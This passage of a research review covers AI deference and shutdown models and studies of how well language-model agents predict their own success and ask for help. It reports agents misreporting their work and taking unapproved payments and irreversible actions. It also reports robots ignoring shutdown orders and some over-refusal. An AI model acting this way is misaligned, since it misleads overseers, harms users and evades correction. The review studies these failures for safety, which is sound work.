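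*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a less obvious error, in which the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. The human gives orders, and the robot decides whether to follow them. A robot that infers the human's preferences and acts on them does better on average than one that always obeys, if the human makes mistakes and the robot's model is right. When the human never makes mistakes, it is best for the robot to always obey.

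This advantage can disappear when the model of the human's preferences is incomplete. Suppose a delivery robot judges routes only by how long they take, and can choose a route of 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The owner orders the 20-minute route because it is the quietest. In the robot's model, the 10-minute route is best if the owner wants a short trip and the 30-minute route is best if the owner wants a long one, but no preference makes the 20-minute route best. The robot therefore treats the order as a mistake and ignores it.

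In simulations, robots whose models were missing features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

### Broader models and self-checks

These results suggest giving robots broader models, so that they consider more possible explanations for an order. This would help in Carey's example. Suppose the robot faces only the last choice, between continuing and shutting down, and the human gives the wrong order 0.5% of the time. If the robot allowed a 10% chance that its formula had the wrong sign, a shutdown order would raise the probability of the harmful combination from 5% to about 91%. Continuing would then have an expected value of about −43, so the robot would shut down. If it allowed only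 a 0.1% chance of a sign error, it would still ignore the order.

The solution therefore requires the designer to include the right kind of error and give it enough probability. Carey objects that a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far too much to compute. Practical systems use approximations, which can also contain errors.

Another solution is for the robot to test its own model. Milli and colleagues had a robot obey its first ten orders while checking whether its model would have led it to follow each one. For the type of robot they used, a correct model should almost always lead the robot to follow an order when that order is the only evidence. If the model would have led it to follow too few of the orders, the robot concluded that the model was missing something and kept obeying. This robot did better than one without the test when its model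 was missing features, and eventually did just as well when none were missing.

The test can detect a wrong model only when the model fails to explain an order. Carey gives the example of a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one. The human always orders the good one. The robot records both under the same name, so it predicts every order correctly and passes the test. It then always performs the bad action, so if the good action were shutting down, the robot would never shut down.

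### Incomplete preferences

The models so far assume that a person can always say which of two options is better, or that they are equally good. But some choices involve values that are hard to compare. In a follow-up paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli and colleagues argue that AI systems need to represent such incomplete preferences.

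Suppose option A scores 3 for privacy and 1 for convenience, and option B scores 1 and 3. A person's choice between them depends on how much weight they give each value at that moment. With a weight of 0.55 on privacy and 0.45 on convenience, A wins by 2.1 to 1.9. With the weights swapped, B wins by the same margin. A person whose weights shift slightly will choose A on one day and B on another.

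If the robot assumes a single scale of value, it treats these changes as mistakes. A robot that is certain about what the human wants and expects the human to make mistakes never defers. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers often create this problem when they train language models on human preferences, because they make people choose one of two answers without letting them say that they can't compare the two.

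Their solution is to let people give that answer and have the robot learn several scales of value. If the human is rational and asking carries no penalty, deferring is then never worse than acting or doing nothing, even for a robot with no uncertainty. But the robot may still have no reason to prefer deferring when the options are hard to compare. If the human really makes mistakes, a robot with no uncertainty still does better by not deferring. Benavoli and colleagues expect a robot that learns several scales to defer more often because it has more to be uncertain about, but they didn't test this.

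Another proposal makes the robot's own preferences incomplete. Thorstad describes work by Thornley and by Cullen and colleagues on agents that have no preference between runs of different lengths. Such an agent can prefer one five-step run to another, but it doesn't prefer five steps to two, so it has no reason to resist being stopped early. Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to collect as many coins as possible for each length of run, without favouring any length.

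Thorstad objects that this makes the agents less useful. In one example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it to collect more coins, while the trained agent chooses between the two lengths at random. The number of coins it can miss has no upper limit, because the longer run could contain any number. The proposal also addresses only part of the handoff problem, since an agent with no reason to resist shutdown may still have no reason to ask for help.

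Benavoli and colleagues propose ranking obedience to a shutdown order above any amount of success at the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly uses separate rewards in a fixed order of priority, with safety ahead of the task. A robot with such a ranking obeys a shutdown order however confident it is about the task, but someone still has to notice the problem and give the order.

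## How well language-model agents predict their own success

The off-switch models take the robot's beliefs as given. With language-model agents, researchers can test one such belief by asking an agent how likely it is to succeed at a task and comparing its answers with the results. Agents usually overestimate their chances. The timing of the estimate also matters for handoff, because an estimate made before the work can determine who does the task, while a later one can only determine whether someone checks the result.

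### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems from real software projects. The average solution changes 107 lines across four files. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and automated tests determined whether each patch, or set of code changes, worked. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the project's files but not run the tests, and it made its estimate at one of three stages:

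- Before the work, it saw only the task and the project.
- During the work, it also saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the first agent's steps.
- After the work, it saw the finished patch. In a variant of this stage, the prompt told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
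| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

A constant forecast would have had a better (lower) Brier score than the models' own reviews of their finished patches. Giving every GPT-5.2-Codex patch a 35% chance of success yields a score of 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23, while the model's reviews scored 0.40. The corresponding scores are 0.20 and 0.36 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.17 and 0.65 for Gemini 3 Pro.

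The estimates also ranked the patches poorly. The table gives the AUROC values, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper reports them.

| Model | Before | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |

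Only one of these intervals lies entirely above 0.5, the level of chance. The intervals are wide because there were only 100 tasks, and Gemini solved 22 of them. Sampling error could explain the differences in ranking, but the overconfidence is far too large for that.

For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked tasks by likelihood of success slightly better than reviews of the finished patch did. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because the agent might not know the setting's exact internal name. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer estimated an 82% chance of success, but the patch failed.

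Agreement between models did not make their forecasts reliable either. Before starting work, all three models put their chances of success on the same side of 50% for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared forecasts were correct.

The agents' confidence fell as they worked. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and GPT's dropped from 67% to 47%. Confidence fell about equally in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, and the averages for the two groups stayed within 5 percentage points of each other. Claude's estimates fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38). A rule that called in a person when confidence dropped would therefore have interrupted successful runs about as often as failed ones.

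GPT's overconfidence fell from 32 points to 12 over the run, but its AUROC was 0.53 at both the start and the end, so it got no better at telling its successes from its failures. Checking only its calibration could therefore give the false impression that it had learned to do so. Gemini may be a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

### Whether looking for bugs adds information

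Prompting the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. The reviewer may find real faults, which would lower its confidence mainly in bad patches. Or it may give every patch a lower number, which improves calibration whenever the original numbers were too high.

To separate the two, Kaddour and colleagues measured how far the prompt lowered estimates for patches that worked and for patches that failed.

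| Model | Fall on working patches | Fall on failing patches | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

The prompt lowered GPT's estimates overall but did not better separate passing patches from failing ones. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from raw scores to observed success rates, reduced GPT's expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while the prompt reduced it only to 0.30. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on failing patches than on passing ones, as they should if the reviewer finds real bugs, but with so few tasks these differences could be due to chance.

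In some cases, the reviewer prompted to look for bugs found a real problem that the ordinary reviewer missed. One failed patch made a one-line change, adding a book identifier to the list of fields that a library website requests from its search engine. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the code further, noticed that a later step would drop the field from the output, and gave the patch a 25% chance. Reviews with the bug-finding prompt cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for ordinary reviews.

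### What a threshold of 0.7 would let through

Across all models and types of estimate, 62% of the estimates for failing tasks were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 0.3. The share of failing tasks rated 0.7 or higher was 72% in ordinary reviews of finished patches and 45% in reviews that looked for bugs.

Suppose a team accepts any patch whose estimated probability of success is at least 0.7 and sends the rest to an engineer. The three models averaged 28 successes per 100 tasks, which leaves 72 failures. If 62% of the failures pass the threshold, the team accepts about 45 bad patches. Even if it also accepts all 28 good ones, 61% of the accepted patches are bad. With calibrated estimates, that share would be at most 30%.

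The cost formula gives 0.7 as the right threshold when an error costs 3.3 times as much as a review. The table uses that ratio, with the cost of one review as the unit, and the favorable assumption that the rule accepts every good patch.

| Estimates used | Bad patches accepted per 100 tasks | Share of accepted work that is wrong | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types together | 45 | 61% | 176 |
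| Ordinary review | 52 | 65% | 193 |
| Review looking for bugs | 32 | 54% | 148 |
| None (an engineer reviews everything) | 0 | none accepted | 100 |

The rule costs more than reviewing every patch, whichever estimates it uses. A higher threshold wouldn't help with Gemini, because its estimates after finishing a task clustered near 100% whether or not the patch worked. Recalibration would prevent the bad acceptances, but mostly by handing the work to humans. GPT's estimates had an AUROC of 0.58, so after recalibration they would probably lie close to its 35% success rate, and almost no patch would reach the 0.7 threshold.

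### Contracts that pay or cost a dollar

An agent that overestimates its chance of success might still act cautiously if it allowed for its overconfidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this by having models act on their forecasts.

Their first experiment measured only the forecasts. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families predicted whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python problems, after a warning that a failure would be a very costly mistake. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at predicting which problems they were more likely to solve. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

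In the second experiment, the models received a series of nine contracts, each for one Python problem. Correct code earned a dollar and incorrect code cost a dollar, and the model could decline. If p is the chance of success, the expected profit in dollars is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so an agent that wants the highest average profit should accept whenever p is above 0.5. The researchers chose the problems so that half were ones the models could solve and half were ones they couldn't. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, as would declining every contract, while perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract. The models could see their earlier contracts and results, and the prompt told them to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

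Some models learned from failure. Profits rose considerably for the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, and by the fifth contract Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts it was offered. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. The models that learned did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, since their ability to tell solvable from unsolvable problems improved only slightly. After nine contracts, all the models still predicted success rates above 50%.

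A small drop in stated confidence could produce a large drop in acceptances because the models were risk averse. For each level of accumulated profit, Barkan and colleagues found the confidence cut-off that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. At the cut-off, a model should be indifferent between the two choices, which reveals how it values money. Suppose the cut-off is 0.7 when the profit is zero, and give a profit of zero a value of 0 and a one-dollar gain a value of 1. If u is the value of a one-dollar loss, then

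0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × u = 0,

so u is about −2.3. This model treats losing a dollar as 2.3 times as bad as winning one is good. If many of its estimates lie just above 0.7, a slight loss of confidence will make it decline many contracts.

The cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all decisions, so the models applied them consistently, and Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' choices were approximately rational given their estimates. They also checked that each model's inferred value of money rose with its profit, but this adds no evidence, because their formula guarantees it for any cut-off between 0 and 1. The models' consistency is enough to attribute most of the loss to their estimates. A model with a cut-off of 0.7 that estimates an 80% chance of solving a problem accepts it and expects to earn 60 cents. If the real chance is 50%, it earns nothing on average, and an accurate estimate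 would have led it to decline.

In the first two experiments, reasoning models ran without their usual step-by-step thinking, because with it they could have solved the problem before forecasting. The results may therefore understate how well such models predict their own success in ordinary use.

### How confidence changes over a long run

The third experiment by Barkan and colleagues didn't have this restriction. Five OpenAI and five Claude models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software repairs, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After each call, the model estimated its chance of success.

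All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, so at first their confidence better separated successes from failures. They then slowly gained confidence on tasks they went on to fail, and their AUROC, which measures this separation, fell below its starting value. Most of the OpenAI models improved on this measure as they worked. The reasoning models did no better than the others, even with step-by-step thinking switched on.

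Confidence therefore rose in the Sonnet models but fell in Claude Opus 4.5. One difference is that the Sonnet models judged their own work in progress, while Opus 4.5's estimates came from a fresh copy that read the record. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that stated confidence exceeded actual success with all three methods it tested, and suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it. But the two studies also used different models, tasks and prompts, so the cause is unclear.

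Agents that search for information can judge their success much better at the end of a run than partway through. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five open-weight models answered expert questions and searched the web for obscure facts, stating their confidence at every step. At the last step, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through a run, neither stated confidence nor any other signal exceeded 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way.

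Li and colleagues attribute the late rise to changes of direction. On one web-search benchmark, 87% of runs switched to a new approach at least once, and confidence in an abandoned approach does little to predict whether the final answer is correct. Final confidence was 15 points above the average for the first 70% of the run when the answer was correct, and 6 points below it when the answer was wrong. Handoff decisions for this kind of work should therefore wait for the agent's final estimate. Finished patches may be harder to judge than search answers because the patch reviewers couldn't run the tests, whereas a search agent can find a page that confirms its answer.

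A high AUROC may also come partly from distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones, as it did for Laya on the Doom questions. Such confidence can help decide which tasks to give to a person, but not which finished attempts at the same task need checking. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) raises this problem for failure predictors in general.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) shows how well shortcuts such as step number and output length can predict failure. On simulated household, text-game and shopping tasks, a formula that used only those two features had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.86, because they are strongly related to whether a step belongs to a failing run. The stated confidence of the small model Qwen2.5-7B had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.58 on the same tasks.

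### Small, large and newer models

Small models are attractive for local use, where handing hard tasks to a person or a larger model would be especially valuable. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two 9-billion-parameter models with the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 on terminal tasks, such as configuring a server or repairing code. After reading each task, each model estimated its probability of success five times, and the researchers compared the average estimate with the model's success rate over up to 32 attempts.

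| Model | Success on TBLite | Overconfidence on TBLite | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Overconfidence on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

On TBLite, the easier benchmark, these figures imply average predictions of about 86%, 77% and 80%. The predictions differ by at most 9 points, while the success rates differ by as much as 31. On one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none, but applying the same handoff threshold to both forecasts would lead to the same decision.

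The results don't isolate the effect of model size. Tmax-9B is a further-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B with the same number of parameters, and its gap on TBLite was 16 points smaller, mostly because it solved more tasks. GLM-5.2 was the only large model in the comparison. It was the best calibrated, but its Brier score on TBLite was 0.21, slightly worse than the 0.20 from predicting 73% for every task.

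Suvarna and colleagues also tested how well the models judge finished work. Each model read 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at the same task and picked the one it thought most likely to have succeeded. On TBLite, a random pick succeeded 42% of the time, Qwen's own picks 54%, and GLM-5.2's picks 65%. A perfect judge's picks would have succeeded 85% of the time.

Some newer models still overrate their own work. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch and then score their work from 0 to 100. The real score was the share of hidden tests that the program passed, so the agents were judging quality, not estimating their probability of success. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated its own. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, often by more than 10 points.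 But when Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to rebuild the programming language PHP, both guessed about 70 and scored 7 and 14.5 respectively.

Newer agents can also misreport what they have done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, sets of files to review. When an agent hadn't opened every file, its final report hid or denied this in 80.4% of cases.

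### How tasks and prompts affect the estimates

How overconfident a model appears depends on how hard the tasks are. Suppose a model gives every task a 75% chance of success. On a benchmark where it succeeds 35% of the time, it is overconfident by 40 points, and on routine work where it succeeds 95% of the time, it is underconfident by 20. Researchers choose benchmarks such as SWE-bench Pro because current models often fail them, so the overconfidence measured there may be much larger than in everyday use. Opus 5's modest estimates may partly reflect its high scores in the program-rebuilding study, where it passed 96.8% of the tests on average and so had little room to overestimate. An organisation therefore can't apply a correction measured on one benchmark to its own tasks.

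The models' estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Telling reviewers to look for bugs lowered the three models' average estimates by 12 to 15 points for the same patches. In the contract experiment, stated confidence predicted what the models chose to do, which suggests that the numbers are meaningful. But the models gave both the number and the decision in response to the same prompt, and a deployed agent may act without forming an explicit estimate.

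A model may also have better information about its success than its stated estimate reflects. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, trained a simple predictor on the internal activity of three small coding models as they chose their actions. Across nine combinations of model and task type, the predictor's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for the probabilities of the models' output tokens. They didn't test stated confidence, so the study can't show how much of this information a better prompt might bring out.

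## Whether agents ask for help when they should

An agent's forecast of its own success matters for handoff only if it affects what the agent does. An agent that decides for itself whether to ask a person may fail to ask because it misses a gap in its information, or it may notice the problem and carry on anyway. Telling it to ask when unsure does little about a missed gap, because the agent isn't unsure. An agent that notices the problem but carries on needs something that makes it ask about its doubt, such as a rule that blocks the next step until a person replies.

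### Tasks with planted gaps

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, built a test in which agents can't succeed without asking. They took 150 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 150 database tasks from a collection called BIRD, in which the agent writes a query in the database language SQL. Annotators then planted three to five gaps in most tasks, 1,131 in total:

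- In 42% of the gaps, information is missing. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a quick one is.
- Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East, which people define differently.
- The remaining 22% are contradictions. One question asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

The agent has a tool for asking a human, whose part is played by a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a list of the planted gaps. If a question targets a gap, the tool returns the missing information. Otherwise it replies that the question is irrelevant. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without the tool and at least one model came close to a 90% pass rate with all the information. Most failures should therefore come from not asking rather than from a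 lack of skill.

Agents discover many gaps in the information they need only after starting work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could see a database question but couldn't inspect the database, it asked questions about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had full access. A handoff rule that runs only once, before work starts, would miss most of these gaps.

### Scoring the questions

An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so the benchmark also counts wasted questions. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a planted gap, and recall is the share of gaps that its questions resolve. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

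Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five gaps. An agent asks 50 questions, and four of them each resolve a different gap. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, but its precision is only 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is therefore 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%, whereas the ordinary average of precision and recall would be 44%. If the agent had resolved the same four gaps with six questions, its precision would be 67% and its Ask-F1 73%.

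In the results below, a model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model and task type | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
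| Claude Opus 4.6, SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the SQL tasks, but its pass rate fell from 90.7% to 39.3% when it had to ask for help. GPT-5.4's pass rate on the software tasks fell from 67.3% to 1.3%.

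Part of the collapse occurs because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An SQL task has about four gaps. If Opus 4.6 resolves each with a probability of 0.612, and the gaps are independent, it resolves all four in 14% of attempts (0.612⁴). The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is then 36%, close to the observed 39.3%. So an agent can ask about most of the gaps and still fail most of the tasks. Requiring every gap to be resolved is fair if every gap matters, as it does here by design, but in everyday work some wrong guesses do little harm.

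The simulated human is also less helpful than a colleague might be. It resolves only one gap per question, even if the question covers two, and treats very broad questions as irrelevant. In a check against human annotators, it recognised 91% of the relevant questions.

A higher Ask-F1 doesn't always mean a higher pass rate. On software tasks, GPT-5.4 has a higher Ask-F1 than Opus 4.6 because it asks fewer unnecessary questions, but Opus 4.6 passes seven times as many tasks. Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, whereas the cost-based threshold depends on how much worse an error is than a review. If an error is 20 times as bad as a question, an organisation should care much more about recall than precision.

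### Three ways of failing

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failed runs by cause and found that the pattern of causes differed between model families.

The GPT models mostly missed the gaps. They asked between 1.0 and 1.8 questions per task and worked confidently from wrong assumptions. In one run, GPT-5.4 interpreted stable economic conditions in the request as a reference to the "economic_resilience" column and queried it, even though according to the notes supplied with the task, that column didn't exist in the production database. Giving these models the tool barely changed how they failed, because they rarely detected anything to ask about.

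Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed that something was wrong. When it had no way to ask for help, it wrote that it was stuck but still submitted an answer in 45% of the SQL runs in which it pursued the wrong goal or invented information. When it had a tool for asking, it did the same in 40% of such runs. Each percentage is based on only 20 runs.

On the SQL tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per task, and about a third of them addressed a gap. Without the tool for asking questions, 56% of Gemini's tool-use failures came from never running the query it needed, compared with 18% when it had the tool. Most of the remaining failures were queries with wrong details. On the software tasks, Gemini asked only 2.7 questions per task and missed nearly two thirds of the gaps.

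Newer models in the benchmark's full results do better, though unevenly. GPT-5.5 passed 32% of the software tasks, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4, and resolved 55% of the gaps, up from 27%. It passed 27% of the SQL tasks, while Opus 4.6 and its successor, Opus 4.7, each passed 39%. GPT-5.5's combined pass rate of 29% was the highest of the ten models. How agents ask for help can therefore change a lot in one model generation, and these results don't cover Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

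### Training a model to ask

Ordinary training rewards finishing the task, so a model that guesses correctly earns as much as one that asks a useful question. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, with a reward for asking. Each question that addressed a gap in the task's information added 0.3 to the reward, and each irrelevant or repeated question subtracted 0.1. At the end of the task, the model also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

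These numbers imply a threshold for asking. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.3 plus a quarter point at the end, or 0.55. If a question has a probability p of hitting a new gap, asking pays when

0.55p − 0.1(1 − p) > 0,

which means p > 0.15. The reward therefore favours asking even when the model thinks a question will probably be wasted. A team with busy reviewers would want a larger penalty.

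Trinh and colleagues trained one version of the model on 120 SQL tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested both on 30 new tasks of each kind. Precision, recall and pass rate all rose. Each version also asked better questions on the kind of task it hadn't been trained on, although these gains were smaller. They conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it can't resolve. The rise in precision supports this conclusion, because a model that had only learned to ask more often would have wasted more questions. But every task in training and testing had deliberate gaps in its instructions, so the experiment can't show whether the trained model would refrain from asking when the instructions are complete.

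### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for both errors with pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. The agent should complete one task and hold back on the other. In one example, the agent has to check that a policy document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. In the version where it should hold back, the file is marked 2024 but the official register lists 2025. Refusing and asking for clarification both count as holding back, as long as the agent says so openly.

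The 263 pairs are set in 42 simulated workplaces, and each pair has one task where the agent should act and one where it should hold back. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts at random with probability q gets both right with probability q(1 − q), which is never more than 25%.

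Across 17 models, this paired accuracy ranged from 33.0% for GPT-4o to 59.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Model | Acts when it should | Holds back when it should | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 have almost the same score but would need to be handled differently. Gemini acts too readily, while Opus 4.7 also holds back on nearly a quarter of the tasks it should complete. It was the only model that was better at holding back than at acting.

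Skill at a task did little to help a model recognise when to stop. Within each model, success on one task in a pair was slightly negatively correlated with success on the other, at −0.10 on average. The median model failed to hold back on 41% of the partner tasks even when it had completed the "act" task.

Models' accuracy depended more on the kind of problem than on when it appeared. Paired accuracy was highest, at 67%, when models lacked a necessary tool, and lowest, at 28%, when two sources of evidence conflicted. A missing tool is hard to overlook, but when two sources give different dates, for example, an agent can always pick one and continue.

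By the cost formula, an agent should ask more readily when a mistake would do more damage. These agents correctly held back on 58.5% of tasks that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of tasks that involved only providing information. The comparison is rough, because changing something doesn't always risk much damage, but it gives no sign that the models were more careful before making changes.

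A language-model pipeline generated the tasks and the simulated workplaces. Three human annotators reviewed a sample of 100 pairs, and each judged between 94% and 98% of them to be well designed. Each model attempted each task once, so small differences between models mean little.

### When the handoff comes too late

In one of the tasks, the agent has to cancel a flight and book another, but the rebooking instructions contradict each other. A careful agent would work out whether it could make the new booking before it touched the old one. Seven of the 17 models worked in this order instead:

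1. They cancelled the existing flight.
2. They turned to the new booking and found the contradiction.
3. They reported the problem to the user.

The user now has no flight, even though the report in the last step is accurate and might count as a good handoff in a test of the final message alone. Suppose losing the flight is a harm of 20 and having to answer a question is a harm of 1. The total harm is 1 if the agent asks before cancelling and 21 if it asks afterwards.

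The off-switch game explains the difference. Letting the human decide was valuable there because the human could still choose a payoff of 0 by switching the robot off. Once the agent has cancelled the flight, the user can no longer stop the cancellation, so asking about it gains nothing. The user may still be able to repair the damage by finding another seat. An agent therefore has to recognize its doubt and ask while the action can still be stopped, which is one reason for checkpoints on irreversible actions.

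Liu and colleagues compared what agents did with what they told the user, on the tasks where they should have held back.

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Held back without saying so | 17.8% |
| Acted and didn't claim to have held back | 19.7% |
| Acted but claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

An agent that stops silently does no damage, but it doesn't hand anything off, because nobody learns that there is a decision to make. The outcome in the last row is rare overall but more common in some models. On tasks that would change something, GPT-5.1 acted and then claimed to have held back in 10.1% of runs, and GPT-5.2 did so in 8.6%. A person who relied on those messages would have no reason to check.

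### Seeing the problem and acting anyway

Some problems, such as a failed check or a conflict between two records, appear only when the agent uses its tools. In 74% of the failures on tasks with such problems, the problem had appeared in a tool's output before the agent went ahead. This doesn't prove that the agent recognised it, since text in a model's context may not affect what the model does.

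Some runs show more clearly that a model recognized a problem and continued anyway. GPT-5.4 repeated a label marking a document as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that the tool for approving a payment was missing, then sent $500 without approval. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000, and only the low balance in the simulated account stopped them. A payment system that refused transfers without approval would have prevented the $500 payments. Better detection of gaps wouldn't have, because both models had already acknowledged that the approval tool was missing.

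### What happens when an agent is told that it is unsure

An agent that notices a problem may still act because its doubt has too little influence on its decisions. *Nudgeability* (Saxena and Upadhyay, 2026) measured this influence in nine open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families. Each model worked on up to 1,000 problems from each of two sets of multi-step reasoning questions. Just before a model finished reasoning, the researchers inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" into its reasoning. The model could then reason further before it answered or called a tool for help. Everything before the inserted sentence was identical, so any difference in the decision came from that sentence.

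A doubtful sentence led models to ask for help more often than a confident one did in all 18 combinations of model and question set. The median difference was 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

To find out whether the right decisions changed, Saxena and Upadhyay had each model answer the same problems without any tool. A change was well targeted if the model switched to the tool on a problem it got wrong alone, or to answering alone on one it got right. A median of 42% of the changes were well targeted. Choosing at random which decisions to change would have done almost as well, with a median difference of 2 points. Qwen3-4B was the clearest exception, doing nearly 19 points better than random on one question set.

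The poor targeting is partly a consequence of the design. The inserted sentences were unrelated to whether the model was right, so a model that always followed them would score the same as random selection. Accurate confidence could therefore still improve handoff, because a model that follows such a sentence would probably ask at the right times if the sentence were usually true. But the sentences changed decisions largely regardless of whether the model needed help, so an overconfident signal could also lead a model to answer alone when it should ask.

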